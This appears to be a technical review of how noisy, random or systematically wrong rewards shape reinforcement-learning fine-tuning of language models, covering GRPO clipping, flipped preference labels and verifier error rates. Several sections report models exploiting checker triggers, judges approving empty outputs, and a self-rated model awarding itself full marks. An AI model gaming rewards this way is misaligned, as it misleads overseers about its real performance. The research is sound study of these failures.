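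Applying updates one after another, instead of summing them, adds another second-order effect, because each batch moves the parameters before the next batch's gradient is computed. Shigida and Yu (2025), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Accumulation in RLHF*, derive this effect for training that alternates between reinforcing good responses and suppressing bad ones. It nudges the parameters towards regions where both kinds of update point in similar directions. In their one preliminary test, training diverged with summed updates but not with alternating ones. However, the two runs used different learning rates, a mismatch they planned to fix.

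### How normalisation creates a preference

GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes the update a nonlinear function of the scores. Errors that average to zero before the division may therefore not average to zero afterwards.

In a group of two, dividing by the group's standard deviation always gives the higher score an advantage of +1 and the lower score −1. Suppose that agreeing with a user and correcting the user are equally good. A judge model scores corrections exactly, but it overrates agreement by 0.1 nine times in ten and underrates it by 0.9 the tenth time. The error is drawn independently for each response and averages to zero. Agreement still gets the higher score in 90% of comparisons, so its average advantage is +0.8. Without the division, its average advantage would be zero. In a group of 16 with eight responses of each kind, agreement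 still has an average advantage of about +0.36.

The push is part of the expected update, so smaller steps and more updates don't remove it. It occurs only when the noise distribution differs between responses. If every response's error comes from the same distribution, each response has an average advantage of zero by symmetry.

### Training on coin tosses

Coin-toss rewards give each response a 1 or 0 at random, whatever it contains, so the expected policy gradient is zero. Researchers tried them as a baseline for maths training, and some models still improved. Their experiments normally reward answers that an automatic checker confirms, and they use no learned reward model. But PPO and GRPO process rewards the same way whatever their source, so any effect that coin-toss rewards have on the policy through the algorithm could also occur in preference fine-tuning.

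In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba. Random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Before this training, 65% of the model's responses included Python-like code as part of the reasoning, which the model wrote but did not run. Spurious rewards raised that share to more than 90%. Responses with such code were more often correct in this model, so making them more frequent improved the score. The same rewards often had no effect on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

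Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which matters when training makes several updates from one batch of responses. The algorithm compares each token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote the response. With the usual setting of 0.2, a rewarded token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, and a penalised token stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. A token that started at 2% reaches the upper limit at 2.4%, but one that started at 85% can never reach it, since 1.2 × 85% is more than 100%. The upper limit therefore cuts off rewards for unlikely tokens but not for likely ones.

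The lower limit counteracts this, because it protects unlikely tokens from further penalties. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) proved that the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it for a simplified policy, provided that one token holds most of the probability at each position. Language models usually meet this condition. In one 3-billion-parameter model, a single token had at least 99% of the probability at 63% of positions before training. When the same network started from random weights, which make its choices close to uniform, random rewards left entropy roughly constant.

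Park and colleagues then copied a model partway through training and made the same next update with each limit switched on or off. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. With both set to 0.2, the upper limit had the larger effect, and random rewards steadily reduced entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. The result also held with a KL penalty in the loss.

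Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared algorithms on the same kind of Qwen model. RLoo and REBEL, which neither clip nor normalise, left accuracy flat under random rewards and raised it under correct ones. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably under random rewards, but the direction varied, and GRPO improved the model with one random seed and worsened it with another. They also tested a choice between two options with equal average rewards, involving no language or reasoning. GRPO came to favour whichever option was more likely at the start, but the plain policy gradient did not.

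### Why do only some models improve?

Entropy fell steadily in every model family, but scores rose in only some of them, so the fall in entropy cannot alone explain the higher scores. Shao and colleagues propose that clipping strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, and that only some models have existing behaviours that help with maths. There are at least three competing explanations.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to benchmark questions in Qwen's training data, and argues that random rewards help the model recall the answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces this recall to particular layers of the network. However, its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so they would also count any question on which the model improved for another reason.

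Chen and colleagues dispute both clipping and contamination as explanations. They repeated the coin-toss training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with no KL penalty, and accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens. These runs are better evidence against clipping than their calculation that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Under random rewards, the unclipped part points in a new direction at every update, so its effects partly cancel. A consistent push one-seventeenth as large would match its accumulated size after about 17² ≈ 290 updates.

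Their explanation is that noise does less damage to accurate models. In a group of G responses of which n are correct, they define the damage as the advantage that correct responses should have received but didn't. The average damage is n(G − n)/G and its variance is a quarter of that, so both shrink as accuracy rises above one half. This could explain why weaker models fluctuate more, but it doesn't explain an improvement. The average damage equals the whole advantage that correct responses would receive from a perfect checker, so coin-toss rewards remove all of that advantage on average, at any level of accuracy.

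Chen and colleagues' experiments still count against contamination as a full explanation. A smaller, possibly contaminated Qwen model did not make similar gains. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model did improve, but this is weak evidence because the models it came from also showed signs of contamination.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, using newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. It compares two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of general pre-training and one from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of more selective data. Both learned from the same stored responses and random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination.

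| Source of the responses | Model trained | Accuracy before | Mean change (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

Both models were trained on the same responses and rewards, so the number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward can't explain the difference between them. Mao and colleagues conclude that the outcome also depends on the model being trained. They suggest that the later checkpoint had abilities it wasn't fully using, and that training could sometimes bring these out even though the rewards carried no information about which answers were correct.

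The effect of random rewards also depended on the prompt. Another test replaced the maths questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, random rewards raised one checkpoint's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs.

The size of the differences between seeds suggests that jitter caused much of the change in accuracy. When the later checkpoint trained on its own fresh responses, four of eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. The mean gain across all eight was 26.8 points, so the other four must have gained little or nothing. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the mean change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three. The best result also rises as more seeds are run, even if training has no preferred direction. A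 model that starts at 13.5% has far more room to rise than to fall, so large random movements would raise its average accuracy, just as noise raises p when p is below one half.

No single explanation covers all of these results. Clipping reliably lowers entropy, but whether accuracy then rises depends on the model, the prompt and chance. In preference fine-tuning, a habit could therefore spread through the policy even if it has no effect on the reward model's scores. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with spurious rewards as a control. This would show a developer how much a trait changes when the reward is unrelated to it, but one control run would not be enough because results vary so much between seeds. Coin tosses are the extreme case of a noisy checker, with so many errors that no signal is left.

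### Traits that nothing holds in place

A reward model that scores formal and casual answers equally doesn't consistently push the policy toward either. Unless something pulls the policy back, as the KL penalty can, its position on such a trait is the sum of random pushes. In the earlier example without a pull, 10,000 updates at α = 0.01 produced a standard deviation of 1. If the quantity in that example is the log-odds of a trait that starts at 50%, about a third of runs end below 27% or above 73%, while the average over many runs stays at 50%.

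A policy has many traits of this kind. With 50 independent traits, a typical run would end outside that range on about 16 of them, and the set would vary between runs. These deviations average out across runs, but developers usually release only one run, so its users encounter that run's deviations.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, October 2026) shows how far apart runs can end up. Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, its welfare and moral dilemmas. After each answer, a follow-up question had it choose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria to follow. GRPO trained it on those rewards for 600 updates. In 30 runs, the follow-up question told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. In another 30, the question was simply what reward the answer deserved. All 60 runs started from the same model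 and used the same prompts in the same order.

After training, the models behaved very differently from one another. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5 and denied having feelings. The trained models gave themselves names ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China, and many said they had feelings, in some cases human-like ones. Others wrote of bliss or love for the universe, one professed loyalty to the Party, another produced hyphenated nonsense, and one learned to announce that its own answer had earned full marks.

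Zhong describes this as mostly a toy project, in which few of the design choices were tested separately. Many of the trained models also answered yes to almost any question, which inflates the number that appear to claim feelings or consciousness, so Zhong also reports results without those models.

Self-ratings are partly systematic. Before any training, the model gave a single number in 71 of 248 replies to the grading question, and 42 of those numbers were 9. It may also rate some kinds of answer higher than others, and its ratings can change as it changes. If a run drifts by chance towards a style that the model rates highly, training reinforces that style, and the altered model may rate it higher still. Once chance had made the runs slightly different, the expected updates would push them further apart, so they would separate faster than with coin-toss rewards. Training the same model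 on the same prompts with coin-toss rewards would show how much of the variation between runs comes from accumulated noise and how much from this feedback.

Training can push a model towards a particular trait even when the reward doesn't specify that trait. *What am I, if not an AI?* rewarded two models for not describing themselves as language models, without instructing them what to be instead. Most runs of Mistral 7B settled on the same persona, a Catholic American woman. Runs of Llama 3.1 8B produced more varied personas, though mostly working-class characters from rural America. Neither model was rewarded for a particular persona, so the difference presumably comes from what each was already likely to say once its usual answer earned less reward. Agreement between runs therefore doesn't prove that the reward favoured the shared result.

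## What happens in training runs where the reward is corrupted on purpose?

Researchers can test predictions about drift and jitter by corrupting a reward in a known way, training a policy on it, and comparing the result with a policy trained on the uncorrupted reward. In preference fine-tuning, the simplest way to corrupt the reward is to flip some of the preference labels.

### Flipped preference labels

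*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) used an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. A 770-million-parameter language model wrote eight responses to each prompt. The researchers paired the responses, labelled the pairs with the true reward, corrupted some of the labels and trained the smaller model on them with DPO. They then measured its win rate, the share of test prompts on which its response had a higher true reward than the starting policy's.

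On both tasks, summarising Reddit posts and helpful dialogue, the win rate fell faster as the flip rate rose. Below a flip rate of 30%, flipping another ten percentage points of the labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points, but above 40% the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved on the starting policy when 45% of the labels were wrong, but the win rate fell below 50% when the labels were random.

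Part of this pattern arises because the win rate changes little while one policy is far ahead of the other. Suppose that flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the policy's average gain in true reward by 1 − 2ε, as it does for close pairs, and that with clean labels this gain is twice the standard deviation of the difference between two responses' rewards. The win rate is then 98% with clean labels, 95% at 10% flips, 88% at 20%, 79% at 30%, 66% at 40% and 50% at 50%. The first ten points of flips lower the win rate by about 3 points and the last ten by about 16, although both reduce the average gain by the same amount.

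Gao, Alon and Metzler compared three kinds of noise: uniform flips, flips that were more likely on close pairs, and random errors added to each response's score before the comparison. At equal flip rates, all three did similar damage. A stronger KL penalty did not help and sometimes hurt. Dropping close pairs helped against the second and third kinds, because their flips are concentrated in those pairs. However, the researchers identified close pairs using the true reward, which developers don't have.

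None of these kinds of noise depended on any feature of a response other than its true reward. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead gave each pair of responses a flip score based on features such as their lengths, and flipped the preference label of every pair whose score exceeded a threshold. They then trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, with DPO and had another model compare its responses with those of the starting policy. The table shows how many clean test pairs the trained policy ranked correctly and how often its responses beat the starting policy's.

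| Labels flipped | HH_Golden, ranked correctly | HH_Golden, win rate | UltraFeedback, ranked correctly | UltraFeedback, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 87% | 68% | 67% |
| 10% | 94% | 34% | 62% | 60% |
| 20% | 84% | 30% | 59% | 56% |
| 30% | 73% | 21% | 55% | 65% |
| 40% | 59% | 27% | 52% | 64% |

In HH_Golden, preferred and rejected responses are easy to tell apart. Uniform flips should barely affect how the policy ranks such pairs, but here the share ranked correctly fell roughly in step with the flip rate. The policy seems to have learned the flipped labels about as well as the correct ones, which is possible because the features that determined the flips were visible in the text.

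The collapse in the win rate is harder to explain, because at 10% flips the policy still ranked 94% of pairs correctly, yet its own responses lost about two times in three. The DPO loss gives wrong labels more weight as training proceeds, as *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also points out, and this probably contributed to the collapse. With pairs this easy, correct labels soon contribute almost nothing to the updates, so the flipped 10% could dominate them.

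The opposite happened on UltraFeedback, where ranking accuracy fell almost to chance but the win rate with 40% of labels flipped was close to its clean value. The clean run also used a larger training set, so the comparison isn't strictly like for like. For larger models trained on UltraFeedback, the win rate did fall between 20% and 40% flips, from 63% to 56% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46% to 35% for Mistral-7B.

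*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, a 2025 theoretical analysis, concludes that label noise does less harm when the data is well separated. The HH_Golden result shows that this does not always hold. In these runs, noise did more harm on the better-separated dataset, probably because the label flips depended on the content.

### Why automatic checkers give sharper evidence

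Experiments on preference data rarely have a clean baseline. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels on 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs that nobody had deliberately corrupted. If the reward model was right every time, flipping a random 20% of the labels would raise the share of wrong ones to 34%. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026), ordinary DPO got steadily worse as more labels were flipped. The paper's modified loss, which discounts or reverses labels that the policy strongly contradicts, did better with 10–30% of labels flipped than ordinary DPO did with none flipped. One possible reason is that the original labels already contained errors.

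Even someone who knew the true reward could not reliably identify the flipped labels. Luo and colleagues show that if a label is as likely to be flipped as not, and the two responses' true rewards differ by d, the best possible guess from that label about whether it was flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). When the rewards differ by one point, that probability is 27%.

In mathematics and programming, a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code against tests. Training on these results is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Researchers can treat a reliable checker as the true reward, corrupt its results at an exact rate, and still measure true performance at every update. Most of the precise evidence about corrupted rewards therefore comes from these tasks, where the reward is usually 1 or 0 and there is no learned reward model.

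### Random errors and the sign of J

A checker can reject a correct response, which is a false negative, or accept a wrong one, which is a false positive. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses it accepts, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses it accepts. The difference is Youden's index:

J = TPR − FPR

A perfect checker has J = 1, one that reverses 40% of its verdicts at random has J = 0.2, and the coin-toss rewards of the previous section have J = 0. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive how J affects GRPO training when errors are random, meaning their probability depends only on whether the response is correct.

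The policy answers a given question wrongly with probability p. Correct responses receive an average reward of TPR and wrong ones receive FPR, so the gap between them is J = TPR − FPR. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so in a large group the gap in average advantage is J/σ, where σ² = q(1 − q) and q = TPR − Jp is the average reward.

The policy gradient turns this gap into a change of −α · p(1 − p) · J/σ in the log-odds of a wrong answer, where α is the step size. A small change in log-odds changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much, so the average change in p per update is

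−α · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive, so wrong answers become rarer when J is above zero, have no drift when it is zero, and become more common when it is below zero. The size of J affects only the speed of the change. Rad and colleagues conclude that random noise changes the rate of learning but not its eventual outcome, provided that J is positive and training continues long enough.

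Noise makes training less predictable. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group to about the same spread, so a worse checker reduces the drift per update but leaves the jitter about as large. With σ held fixed, a checker with J = 0.3 needs about 3.3 times as many updates as a perfect one to produce the same drift, and accumulates about 1.8 times as much jitter over those updates.

With a KL penalty, noise in the checker also affects where training ends up. Training settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull towards the reference policy, and Rad and colleagues show that this point depends on J. In the simpler objective without division by σ, the optimum adds J/β to the reference policy's log-odds of a correct answer. If the reference policy is right 20% of the time and β is 0.5, a perfect checker leads to 65% accuracy and a checker with J = 0.3 leads to 31%, a gap that more training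 would not close.

### The code-generation runs

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, which initially solved 12.8% of their Python problems on the first attempt. They trained it for 1,410 updates with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty, while randomly flipping the unit tests' verdicts, and ran each condition five times. The last column below shows the predicted initial learning speed relative to training with a perfect checker. The prediction uses the exact average for groups of eight and assumes that every problem is equally hard.

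| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Final accuracy | Change (points) | Predicted initial speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 | 27% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 | −8% |

The gains follow the predicted order and roughly the predicted sizes down to J = 0. In the last row, a checker only slightly worse than chance should have lowered accuracy slowly, but it destroyed almost all of the model's ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that responses that grew past the length limit may be part of the cause. The software gave these zero reward, which added false negatives and would have lowered J further.

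The two rows with J = 0.3 show that the speed does not depend on J alone. With 70% false positives, about five in six of the initial rewards went to wrong programs, whereas with 70% false negatives, rewards were rare but always went to correct ones. The formula accounts for this through σ, which is smaller with false negatives. It also predicts that false negatives are the milder error only until accuracy passes 50%, after which the order reverses. The paper instead links the gap to a result about late training, where error falls faster without false negatives, but that result implies that the checker with false positives should have done better here, and it did worse.

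These runs confirm that the sign of J matters when errors are random, but they were too short to show that noisy and clean training reach the same final accuracy.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

Real checkers make mistakes in patterns that a policy can learn. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on a property of the response. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo 3 7B to add several decimal numbers, using 500 updates per condition, then measured how often a single response to a new question was correct.

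| Error added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
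| Rejects correct answers without that marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers less than 100% off | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues call the mildest outcome a delay, meaning that accuracy rises more slowly but ends near the clean result. Random errors mostly had this effect, though OLMo was still 13.5 points behind the clean run after 500 updates when the checker rejected half of OLMo's correct answers. At the same J of 0.5, false positives harmed Qwen more than false negatives did, while the reverse was true for OLMo. Both models' accuracy crossed 50% during training, the point at which, in theory, the more harmful type of error changes.

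Systematic false negatives also mainly delayed learning, because the policy could learn to avoid whatever the checker rejected. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repeated words that fooled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. A developer tracking only accuracy would have seen the delay but missed a large change in how the models wrote.

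The policy rewarded for saying "Certainly" learned to open with that word and then usually reasoned correctly. But once every response in a group earns the reward, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, so accuracy plateaus early. With the rule that accepted near misses, this happened after about 50 updates.

The "python" rule produced a collapse. The checker rewarded the word, but the model learned a whole way of answering that went with it. It wrote Python-like code that nobody ran, then invented an output, which led to wrong results. The same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapse appeared in OLMo 3 32B.

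A less reliable trigger did less harm. When the checker rewarded "python" only 80% of the time, training was slow but accuracy did not stay near zero, and at 50% the policy stopped exploiting the word. This may be because responses with the trigger, if they are nearly always wrong, average a reward of about 0.5 under the 50% rule, so answering correctly earns more reward once its success rate exceeds one half. Under the original rule, "python" always earned 1, so answering correctly could never earn more.

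### Predicting which triggers do damage

To find out why some triggers are worse than others, Egashira and colleagues measured two properties of each trigger before training. The first is its initial frequency, the share of the policy's responses that contain it. The second is its conditional advantage:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over responses y that contain trigger t

A* is the advantage a perfect checker would assign, so C(t) is positive when responses with the trigger tend to be better than average. On a question the policy gets right 20% of the time, a correct response has an advantage of 2 and a wrong one −0.5. If a trigger had a conditional advantage of −0.13 on that question, about 15% of the responses containing it would be correct.

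The researchers chose 51 three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5–15% of its responses. For each phrase, they trained one policy with a checker that accepted any response containing that phrase. Four of these runs illustrate the pattern.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
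| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases associated with correct work usually led to plateaus, whether common or rare. Phrases associated with wrong work led to collapse if common, but tended to disappear if rare. The policy trained on "reason step by" ended up repeating the prompt, which contains those words, without answering the question.

The initial error rate did not predict this. At the start of training, at most about 15% of wrong responses could have contained "reason step by", so J was about 0.85 or higher. The same model did far better with random false positives at 50%, where J was only 0.5. Random errors keep J constant, but here the false-positive rate rose and J fell as the policy learned to use the phrase.

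In a second comparison, the researchers halved the range of the rule that accepted near misses, so that it accepted errors on only one side of the correct answer. The new checker made strictly fewer mistakes but led to worse policies, especially for OLMo. Accepting errors on only one side pushes the policy consistently in that direction, whereas accepting them on both sides favours neither high nor low answers.

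*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, describes the damage as following conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. In the covariance rule from earlier, that product is the covariance between the trigger and the true advantage, so its sign shows whether a perfect reward would initially make the trigger more or less common. But the product can't predict the damage alone. Of the four phrases above, the two with negative products had the best and the worst outcomes.

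The product also leaves out the effect of the false reward. Responses containing "let me verify" always earn 1, so they never score below their group's average, and training that adjusted each response separately would not push the policy to drop the phrase. Presumably the policy's way of working changed as it learned to add correctly, and the phrase disappeared before the false reward could make it common. With one run per phrase, some of the differences could also be due to chance.

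### Is 40% noise tolerable?

Published conclusions about noisy checkers seem to contradict each other. Ang Lv and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark with the rewards reversed on 40% of training questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Zhu and Kang's 2026 paper is titled *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Gupta and Joshi find that accounting for the kind of noise and the training setup resolves most such conflicts.

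Lv and colleagues reversed verdicts, which rewards all wrong answers to a question equally, whereas Zhu and Kang replaced the reference answers with wrong answers the model itself had given, so the checker rewarded a specific mistake the model already tended to make. The model's average score on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the reference answers replaced, and the drop grew steadily to 9.8 points with all of them replaced.

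The effect also depends on whether verdicts are flipped for whole questions or for single responses. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping every verdict in up to 15% of groups, where a group is the set of responses to one question, kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run. Flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO's normalisation is a likely cause. If all eight responses to a question are wrong, flipping the whole group gives each a reward of 1, and equal rewards produce no update. Flipping 10% of individual verdicts gives such a group unequal rewards 57% of the time, and normalisation then amplifies these differences, which are pure noise.

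Models also differ in how they respond to corrupted rewards. In the experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although J was 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. The theory describes average drift, and random fluctuations may cause a model that starts with few correct answers to collapse before the drift can improve it.

The accuracy lost to noise also depends on the training budget, the KL penalty and clipping. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes with a KL penalty and no clipping, and random flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points depending on the model. Restoring clipping in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. These losses don't contradict Rad and colleagues, who assume unlimited updates and no penalty when they argue that noisy training catches up.

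A 40% flip rate is therefore tolerable for some models when the errors are random and training is long enough. The evidence for even this limited claim is narrow, because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in the synthesis used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics.

### From checkers to learned reward models

With a learned reward model, J is replaced by the mean reward gap, which is the average score of correct responses minus the average score of wrong ones. For a checker that gives 1 or 0, this gap equals J. Its sign still gives the initial direction of training under weak optimisation, though at small β a few very high scores can outweigh it, as in the earlier example. A reward model's two error rates don't include those scores. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. These rates give a J of 0.59 but don't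 show how highly the model scored the wrong responses it accepted.

Continuous scores also remove the cause of the plateaus, because a reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score. After normalisation, differences of a hundredth of a point within a group can produce advantages as large as those from differences of a whole point. Small reward errors can keep changing the policy after the real improvements run out. With a learned reward model, true reward is therefore more likely to rise and then fall, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured, than to settle at a stable plateau.

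The results for random checker errors carry over least to fitted reward models, because Rad and colleagues used fresh noise, whereas a fitted model's errors are persistent and many of them follow visible features. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard reward model on a set in which the rejected responses were deliberately longer and better formatted. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with response length. Length in this case works like a trigger whose reward increases as the policy writes longer responses.

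Language models used as judges make similar mistakes, and policies do learn to exploit them. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. In another, ten runs on maths problems differed only in their random seeds. Five collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge approved, and the policies became stuck there within about 170 updates. Jitter probably determined which policies encountered the error, and the judge's consistent approval then produced the drift.

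## Which training choices reduce jitter, and which reduce drift?

Larger batches might have changed how many of those ten runs sampled the empty responses, but the judge would still have approved those responses. Some training choices reduce the random part of the update without changing the reward error, and only a few reduce the error itself. Others limit how far the error can move the policy, but they usually limit intended learning too.

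### Smaller steps

A smaller step size α does not change the biased resting point, but it makes the policy take more updates to get there and scatter less around it.

In a run of fixed length, though, the policy may stop well short of that point. Halving α halves the time that a fixed number of updates covers on the differential equation's curve. This helps when the intended change is faster than the unwanted one. Suppose a run is long enough for 95% of an intended change and 26% of an unwanted change that is ten times as slow. Halving the step size, with the same number of updates, reduces these to 78% and 14%, so the developer loses less than a fifth of the improvement and avoids nearly half of the drift. If the unwanted change is faster, the balance gets worse. A smaller step size can also help when the true reward rises and then falls, a pattern that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found, because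 the run may end closer to the peak.

### Larger batches and averaged weights

Suppose each update averages the gradient over B prompts with G responses each. The variance of its noise is

V₁/B + V₂/(BG)

where V₁ is the variance between prompts and V₂ is the variance between responses to the same prompt. More prompts shrink both terms, but more responses per prompt shrink only the second. If V₁ and V₂ are equal, going from 8 to 16 responses for each of 64 prompts lowers the variance by 6%. Doubling the number of prompts requires just as many extra responses and halves it. GRPO still needs several responses per prompt to form its groups.

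Early in a run, with plain updates and independent responses, the ratio of drift to jitter grows with the square root of the total number of responses used so far. A developer with a fixed number of responses therefore can't change that ratio by adjusting the step size or batch size. With Adam, reducing noise with a larger batch can also speed up drift, so the developer may need a smaller step size to move the policy the same distance.

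None of this changes what the reward model favours. Averaging four scores for each response would halve the fresh noise from a judge that samples its verdicts, but a fitted reward model would return the same score four times. Redistributing the reward within a response has the same limitation. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide each response's score among its sentences and then among its tokens, and they report that this makes training more stable. The reward model stays fixed and the shares add up to the original score, so a response that the model overrates still gets too much reward. If the method correctly attributes the excess to a flattering sentence, the policy might even learn to flatter sooner.

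Developers can also average the policy's weights over the later part of a run. Boris Polyak and David Ruppert independently developed this method, called iterate averaging, around 1990. In the earlier example with a constant pull, averaging the last 10,000 iterates at α = 0.01 would cut the standard deviation from 0.071 to about 0.01 but leave the mean at its biased value of 0.2.

Averaging helps less in a short run with no effective pull. An average over the whole run gives early updates more weight, because they affect more of the iterates. This has the same effect as the linearly falling step size described earlier, with half the drift and 58% of the jitter. Averaging the final weights of four separate runs would halve the jitter without reducing the drift, but it requires four runs. It also depends on the runs ending in the same low-loss region, since averaging two good networks can produce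 a bad one.

### A larger β, an earlier stop and better labels

The KL penalty acts as a spring. For a trait with probability p and log-odds θ, the mean field of penalised training, including the reward error, is

p(1 − p) · [Δr + δ − β(θ − θ_ref)]

where Δr is the true reward gap between responses with and without the trait, δ is the reward model's error in that gap, and θ_ref is the reference policy's log-odds. The last term pulls θ back with a force proportional to its distance from the reference policy. The forces balance at a shift of (Δr + δ)/β. If the advantage has noise of variance s² and each update uses one response, the jitter around that point is about s√(α/(2β)). Doubling β therefore halves the drift and reduces the jitter by a factor of √2.

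Doubling β halves the effect of the error δ, but it also halves the intended change, because β divides Δr and δ alike. In the Sydney example, where the true gap was −0.5 and the error was +1, raising β from 0.5 to 1 would lower the final agreement rate from 40% to 29%. No β could bring the rate below the reference rate of 20%, whereas the true reward would have brought it to 8% at β = 0.5. A larger β helps more against errors that average to zero but vary more in one class of responses than in another, because doubling β cuts their effect on the log-odds to a quarter.

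The KL penalty can take a long time to act. With α = 0.01, β = 0.1 and a trait that appears in 40% of responses, it needs about 4,000 updates to undo 63% of a small displacement. Many runs end sooner, and then the stopping time limits drift more than β does. Early stopping also restricts rare traits more than common ones, because the log-odds of a trait at 1% move about 25 times more slowly at first than those of a trait at 50%, whereas the penalty eventually allows both the same shift. Early stopping therefore protects better than the penalty against rare responses that the reward model badly overrates, but it equally delays learning of rare responses that are good.

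Of these choices, only better reward data reduces δ itself. Collecting more comparisons reduces the part due to chance, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. Reducing the shared part takes different annotators, better instructions or fact-checking.

### Averaging reward models

Suppose M reward models have errors made up of a component they all share and a component specific to each, with all the components independent. The variance of the error in their average score is

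Var(shared) + Var(specific)/M

If the part of the error that all reward models share has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the part specific to each model has 0.4, the total is 0.5 for one model, 0.35 for the average of five, and 0.31 for the average of twenty. Adding more models cannot bring it below 0.3. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, with M unbiased reward models, the policy's true reward approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√M, and adds that flaws the models share limit the gain.

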